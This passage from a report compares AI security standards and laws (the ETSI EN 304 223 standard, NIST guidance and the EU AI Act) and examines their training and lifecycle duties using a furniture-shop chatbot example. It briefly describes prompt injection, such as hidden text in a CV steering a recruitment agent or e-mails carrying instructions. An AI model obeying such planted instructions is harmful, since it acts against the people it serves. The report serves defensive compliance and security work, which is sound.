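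The reports give much better evidence of how companies organise security than of what results they achieve. Microsoft makes product teams responsible for fixing what a separate red team finds, and puts machine-learning flaws through the same incident process as other flaws. It has appointed deputy chief information security officers across its main business areas. According to THE Journal, senior leaders review the Secure Future Initiative every two weeks and the board reviews it every quarter. These arrangements make it harder for developers to assume that security is another team's responsibility.

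Most organisations can't afford all this, but a small one can copy the cheaper parts. The furniture shop could save every successful attack from the security engineer's day of testing, assign each weakness to one person to fix, and repeat the attacks whenever the model changes. If it also recorded how many still worked, it would soon have a better before-and-after measure than any in Microsoft's table.

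## What standards and laws require in training and at each lifecycle phase

Microsoft decided for itself what its engineers have to learn. Companies with fewer resources often take their rules from published texts. Governments and standards bodies have written several on AI security since 2023, most of them voluntary. The European Union's AI Act is law, but its training requirements have been weaker since July 2026, and its requirements on attacks will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

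### Voluntary texts and binding ones

In November 2023, NCSC and CISA published guidelines endorsed by 23 agencies from 18 countries. The guidelines describe what a careful AI provider does but set no conditions for claiming to have followed them. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) kept many of the headings in its *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) but wrote requirements under them. DSIT published the code on 31 January 2025 and planned to submit it to ETSI as the basis for a global standard.

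ETSI published the result as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025 and as a full European Standard, EN 304 223, that December. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting ones. Adoption makes the text a national standard but does not make it law. Estonia adopted it almost immediately, according to the catalogue entry for EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

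DSIT has promised to change its code to match ETSI's text, though its page lists no revision yet. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* notes that the standard builds on both the 2023 guidelines and the British code, so where the three agree, they shouldn't be counted as three independent opinions.

NIST has written two voluntary documents. SP 800-218A, from July 2024, covers the secure development of generative AI. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft, applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. NIST planned to release an initial public draft in 2026, but the preliminary draft still seems to be the latest version.

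The only binding text here is the AI Act of 2024. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended it in July.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Force |
|---|---|---|
| NCSC and CISA guidelines | Final | Voluntary advice |
| British code of practice | Final, but due for an update | Voluntary, with requirements for those who choose to comply |
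| ETSI TS 104 223 | Succeeded by EN 304 223 | As above |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Final | As above |
| NIST SP 800-218A | Final | Voluntary guidance |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft | Voluntary guidance |
| AI Act, Article 4 (AI literacy) | New wording in force since 27 July 2026 | Law |
| AI Act, Article 15 (including cybersecurity) | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Law, for high-risk systems |

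"Shall" can cause confusion because it appears in both laws and standards. In the AI Act it creates a legal duty. In an ETSI standard it marks a requirement, which applies only to an organisation that has chosen to follow the standard or has promised a customer that it will. ETSI uses "should" for recommendations and forbids "must" except in quotations. The British code is also voluntary, but a business that chooses to comply has to meet every provision the code states as required, according to National Law Review's *UK publishes AI cyber security code practice and implementation guide*.

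Even specialist sources can give the wrong impression of a text's status. The entry for the *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in AGORA, a database of AI policy, describes the code as proposed but not yet enacted. A manager could wrongly conclude that a bill was going through Parliament.

### Staff training under the ETSI standard

The first of ETSI's 13 principles is about awareness of threats. Organisations that follow the standard must include AI security in their cyber security training, keep the content up to date and tailor it to people's roles. They must also require all staff to stay aware of the latest threats to AI and any proposed mitigations, and train their developers in secure coding and system design for AI. ETSI recommends, but does not require, spreading updates through several channels, such as bulletins and newsletters.

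At the furniture shop from the threat-modelling example, tailored training might teach the developer to enforce refund limits outside the model. Customer-service staff who take over difficult chats would learn how to recognise attempts to steer the chatbot and whom to tell. The risk analyst would learn to ask who wrote the old support tickets that the shop used to fine-tune the model.

The ETSI standard leaves organisations to decide the syllabus, hours and any tests for staff training, and has no provision for checking what staff have learned. It doesn't explicitly call for training records, although developers have to keep an audit trail of their models, datasets and prompts. The standard defines "training" only in the sense of teaching an AI model.

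ETSI cites nine references for this principle, including Google's guide to its Secure AI Framework, MITRE's list of mitigations, and both a draft and the final version of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. None is an experiment on whether training works, so the duty is based on agreement among experienced people, as is most advice in this field.

In the San Diego phishing trial, staff who had recently taken a compulsory course did little better than those who hadn't, which gives little support to the duty to keep all staff aware of threats. The duty to train developers is more promising because their design decisions have lasting effects.

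NCSC and CISA expected incident responders to be trained in assessing and handling incidents that involve AI. ETSI requires organisations to have an incident plan and test it, but does not mention responders' training separately. An organisation could meet the wording of the standard with a good plan and a security engineer who had never seen a prompt injection, although this would be hard to reconcile with the rule on tailoring training to roles.

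### Duties from design to end of life

ETSI divides most duties among three kinds of organisation. A *developer* creates or adapts a model or system. A *system operator* deploys and maintains the system. A *data custodian* controls who may use the data and protects its integrity. The furniture shop has all three roles because it fine-tuned the model, runs the chatbot and owns the tickets.

The table lists the main requirements in each phase. ETSI prescribes some of the records in the last column, such as the asset inventory and the logs. An assessor could reasonably ask to see the others.

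| Phase | Main requirements | Who holds them | Records that would show compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Train staff; assess security risks before deciding to build; analyse threats; limit the system's permissions; vet outside components and suppliers | Developers and system operators; data custodians check that the use suits the sensitivity of the data | Training materials and results, risk assessment, threat model, list of permissions with reasons |
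| Development | List and protect models, data and prompts; keep training separate from live systems; document public training data; test before release; prepare for incidents | Mostly developers and operators; custodians share the work on the inventory and on data checks | Asset inventory, data sources, file hashes, test results, incident and recovery plans |
| Deployment | Tell users how the system will use their data, what its limits are and when security changes affect them | System operators, with information from developers | Dated copies of user guidance and notices |
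| Maintenance | Provide security updates; log what the system and its users do | Developers produce the updates; operators deliver them and keep the logs | Update history and logs |
| End of life | Delete data and configuration details securely | Developers or operators, together with data custodians | Signed deletion record that covers backups |

Some of the design requirements would affect decisions the shop has already made, such as relying on a person to approve refunds over €50. ETSI's fourth principle requires an organisation that uses human oversight to control a risk to also build, verify and maintain technical measures that make the oversight effective. A rule in the staff handbook would not be enough, because the shop would need to show, for example, that customers can't avoid the limit by splitting a refund.

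During development, the shop would have to keep the tickets out of the live chat service, because ETSI allows non-public training data only in the environments where developers build and train. It would also have to evaluate any released model it planned to use itself, instead of relying on the publisher's scores. If it chose a free model with poor documentation, it would have to justify the choice in writing, assess the risk, add controls and share the explanation with its users. Few customers would read the explanation, but having to write it might make a developer look for a better model.

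ETSI's requirements for deployment are all about communication. It puts testing, incident plans and the protection of infrastructure under development, whereas NCSC and CISA put them under deployment. A manager who compared the two texts phase by phase could wrongly conclude that ETSI does not require an incident plan. It is safer to compare individual requirements, whatever phase they appear under.

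When retiring the chatbot, the shop would have to involve whoever is responsible for the tickets and delete the data and configuration details. ETSI's provision on decommissioning does not expressly mention the model's weights, although its heading refers to the disposal of both data and models. The shop should also delete the fine-tuned weights, including any copies held by a cloud supplier, because they may still contain customers' addresses from the tickets.

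### Where requirements become recommendations

The European Standard has 72 numbered provisions. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* gives the same total for the earlier specification. Sorting the provisions by their wording separates ETSI's requirements from its recommendations. The third column counts every provision with at least one "shall", even if another part of it is a recommendation.

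| Phase | Provisions | With a "shall" | With only "should" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 26 | 18 | 8 |
| Development | 31 | 22 | 9 |
| Deployment | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Maintenance | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| End of life | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 72 | 49 | 23 |

Nearly four fifths of the provisions are about design and development. Maintenance, the phase in which attackers poisoned Tay and the Gmail spam filter, is the only one with more recommendations than requirements. These counts are a crude measure, because one requirement to withstand attacks may take more work than ten documentation requirements.

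ETSI requires system operators to log the actions of the system and its users, but only recommends that they analyse the logs for anomalies and security breaches, so an operator could comply without ever reading them. ETSI also only recommends treating a major update as a new version that needs new security tests, although an update may leave a model vulnerable to an attack it previously resisted.

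One reason for caution about logs is that they may contain customers' personal details. ETSI may also have hesitated to make small operators monitor everything. According to MeriTalk, participants in NIST's May 2026 workshop noted that investigators need records of prompts, outputs and tool use, but that those records may contain sensitive information. The furniture shop could deal with these concerns by restricting access to its logs, deleting them after a fixed period and having one named person check a sample every week.

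Threat modelling has a similar gap. Developers and operators must analyse the threats to their systems, but ETSI only recommends, with a "should", that they cover attacks specific to AI. Its three examples are data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference. Prompt injection appears in the standard's introduction but in none of its 72 provisions, even though NCSC and CISA had named it in 2023 and practitioners ranked it first in the vote for OWASP's list. The examples are not meant to be complete, and ETSI also requires developers to design systems that withstand adversarial attacks in general. But a trainer who built a course from the attacks named in the provisions would leave out prompt injection, which is the attack the shop's chatbot is most likely to face.

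Readers who follow ETSI's reference to NIST's attack taxonomy will also find an old edition, the one that still had "abuse" as a class.

### Roles and training in NIST's two documents

SP 800-218A adds recommendations about AI to NIST's general framework for secure software development, which asks organisations to define security roles, train people for them and periodically review their proficiency. SP 800-218A says that this training should include threats to AI models and possible mitigations. Reviewing proficiency is better than counting attendance, and ETSI has no equivalent. However, SP 800-218A covers building models and integrating them into software but not running the finished system, so it is much less useful to analysts who monitor its logs.

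NIST organises the Cyber AI Profile by six functions (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) instead of by lifecycle phase. The profile also has a wider scope. Within these functions, it covers protecting AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. Only the first of these areas is about attacks on AI. A company could work on the other two by buying an AI tool to sort security alerts and teaching staff about deepfakes, and still have nobody who could recognise a poisoned dataset.

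Betancourt (2026), in *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance*, reports that the draft calls for the relevant teams to understand which business outcomes depend on AI, and to be able to assess the AI's decisions and respond to its errors. This is closer to adversarial literacy than most training duties are, because it describes what people should be able to do. But it covers all errors, so a team could meet it without knowing that someone might have caused an error deliberately.

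Seven of the draft's nine authors work at MITRE, and one of them, Marissa Dotter, co-wrote the announcement about the growth of ATLAS. The finished Profile seems likely to recommend ATLAS, but that recommendation would not be independent support.

Farmer (2026), in *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*, expects the Profile to give business leaders and technology teams a common language. She is a lawyer describing a draft, and cites no test of whether it helps the two groups understand each other better. NIST does not define "AI" in the draft, so leaders and teams may first have to agree on which of the company's systems count as AI.

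### AI literacy in the AI Act

Article 4 of the AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025 to *providers*, which develop AI systems and put them on the market or into service, and *deployers*, which use them at work. It covers their staff and anyone else who operates or uses AI systems on their behalf, such as contractors. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows what changed in July.

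| | Before 27 July 2026 | Since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the organisation has to do | Take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" | Take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" |
| Level that staff have to reach | "Sufficient" | The organisation need not guarantee any particular level for any individual |
| What the measures have to take into account | People's knowledge, experience, education and training; the context; and the people on whom the organisation uses the system | The same |
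| Help from public bodies | Nothing in this article | The Commission has to publish practical examples, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board has to adopt recommendations |

An authority could once ask whether a company's staff knew enough, but now it can ask only whether the company took suitable steps to help them learn. A well-chosen course would therefore probably satisfy the law even if nobody learned anything from it. The steps still have to suit people's knowledge and the way they use AI, so a firm that gave its developers and receptionists the same ten-minute video might fall short.

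The European Union says it made the change because strict duties did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened small firms in particular. The regulation says that data support the point about small firms but gives no figures. The argument is reasonable for a bakery that uses a chatbot to write menus. It is weaker for a company that sells AI agents, and the EU could have kept the stricter duty for such companies. The regulation calls literacy "a strategic priority, regardless of regulatory obligations", but the developers in Mink's interviews mostly learned only what they had to, so a softer duty may well lead to less learning.

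Article 4 does not expressly require knowledge of attacks. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding needed to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, its risks and the harm it can cause. Most of this concerns what AI may do to people, so a course on bias, privacy and invented answers could fit the definition without covering attacks. But context also counts, and it would be difficult to argue that someone made an informed decision to deploy an assistant that reads strangers' e-mails without knowing that those e-mails could contain instructions it might follow. The furniture shop would therefore be wise to include prompt injection in its training.

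Proving compliance is fairly easy. Provimedia's *AI Literacy under Article 4 of the EU AI Act* (2026), a vendor's guide, recommends keeping a traceable internal record of the training and says this follows the Commission's advice. Like much other advice on Article 4, the guide dates from just before the amendment, so readers should check which wording a document describes.

National market surveillance authorities enforce Article 4 in most cases, according to the European Commission's *AI talent, skills and literacy*. The 2026 regulation gives the Commission's AI Office exclusive powers over some systems, mainly those whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model. The AI Office can fine those providers for breaking any applicable provision of the Act, apparently including Article 4. The largest AI developers may therefore have more reason to keep good training records than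 the article's wording suggests.

### The attacks named in Article 15

Article 15 is much more specific about attacks, but it applies only to high-risk systems, such as those that companies use to screen job applications. These systems have to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider's technical measures have to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for:

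- data poisoning
- model poisoning, meaning attacks on pre-trained components used in training
- adversarial examples or model evasion
- confidentiality attacks
- model flaws

The first four roughly match NIST's classes, with "confidentiality" in place of "privacy". The last is a vulnerability, not an attack. The list does not include prompt injection, and the 2026 amendments did not change the article's wording. The general duty should still cover the doctored CV. An applicant may send in a CV but has no authority to instruct the recruitment agent, and the hidden text is also an input designed to make the model go wrong. A lawyer could quickly see this, but a developer who used the list as a set of test cases might miss it.

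The EU has postponed these duties because, it says, technical standards and the national arrangements for assessing systems were late. Recruitment tools and the other uses listed in the Act's Annex III must now comply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws, such as medical devices, must comply from 2 August 2028.

Most systems already on the market when the duties begin will be exempt until their design changes significantly. A company that launches a recruitment agent in November 2027 and doesn't change its design could therefore avoid Article 15 for years, while attackers learn new ways to trick it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

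A new paragraph in Article 42 covers products that also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements. Products that meet that law's conditions will also count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, so manufacturers won't have to prove the same thing twice. It is therefore important that people who assess products under the broader law know about poisoning and evasion.

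Following ETSI's standard would help a provider prepare for Article 15, but it may not be enough to show legal compliance. Under the AI Act, a company is presumed to comply if it follows a *harmonised* standard, one that the EU has requested and listed in its Official Journal for that purpose. NCSC's slides, *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, said that officials wanted the upgrade to a European Standard to align with the AI Act. But the Estonian catalogue lists no EU directive or regulation beside EN 304 223, so a provider should check the Official Journal before relying on the standard.

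Article 15 contains no training duty, but Article 26 will require deployers of high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This is stronger than the new Article 4, because those people must have the competence, not just receive help in developing it. The recruiter who supervises the CV-screening agent would need that competence from December 2027.

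### Paperwork, or a reason to meet

Figures on how these texts affect security are hard to find, and most of those that exist measure opinion. DSIT's *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI* reports that 80% of 123 respondents supported its plan for a code and a global standard, and that between 83% and 90% supported each principle. People who answer a government consultation are not typical of companies that build AI, and they can support a principle without having to follow it. The draft had 12 principles and the final code has 13, so the figures don't quite match the text that organisations now follow.

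Companies may follow these standards and laws to look careful, whether or not the measures work. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggests that regulators and people suing a company could use the Cyber AI Profile to judge whether its security was reasonable, even though the Profile is not binding. Betancourt writes that customers, investors and regulators tend to view organisations that follow such frameworks as more secure. Both claims are probably right.

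The British law firm Mishcon de Reya warns in *A review of the UK government AI security guidance* that an organisation can comply fully with a standard and still have poor security. A rigid focus on compliance can make security worse, especially when compliance and security share a budget. The furniture shop's security engineer has a limited number of days, so time spent polishing an asset inventory leaves less for trying to trick the chatbot.

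Supporters of common duties can reply that such duties give teams a reason to meet, and Mink's interviews suggest that machine-learning and security staff need one. Several of ETSI's requirements provide such a reason. Developers have to include the data custodian in discussions about what data the system needs, if the custodian works for their organisation. They also have to tell operators about threats they cannot resolve, so that operators can add these to their own threat models. Operators have to test a system before deploying it, with the developers' support. At the furniture shop, the first requirement would mean that someone who knew the tickets was present when the developer drew the trust boundary around them.

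The reply is convincing for requirements like these, because one group has to give another information that it lacks, but less so for awareness training, since an attendance sheet would satisfy most assessors. The standard also doesn't make it fully clear who is responsible for what. More than a third of its provisions name developers and system operators together, sometimes joined by "and/or", so each could assume that the other has done the work. Where one company has both roles, the standard doesn't say which of its employees should act.

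A company can fix much of this itself. It can record one person as responsible for each provision, and count a log as reviewed only when the reviewer has noted what they looked for. For training, it could keep the results of a short exercise with planted injections. ETSI asks for none of these records, but the company would learn far more from them than from an attendance list.
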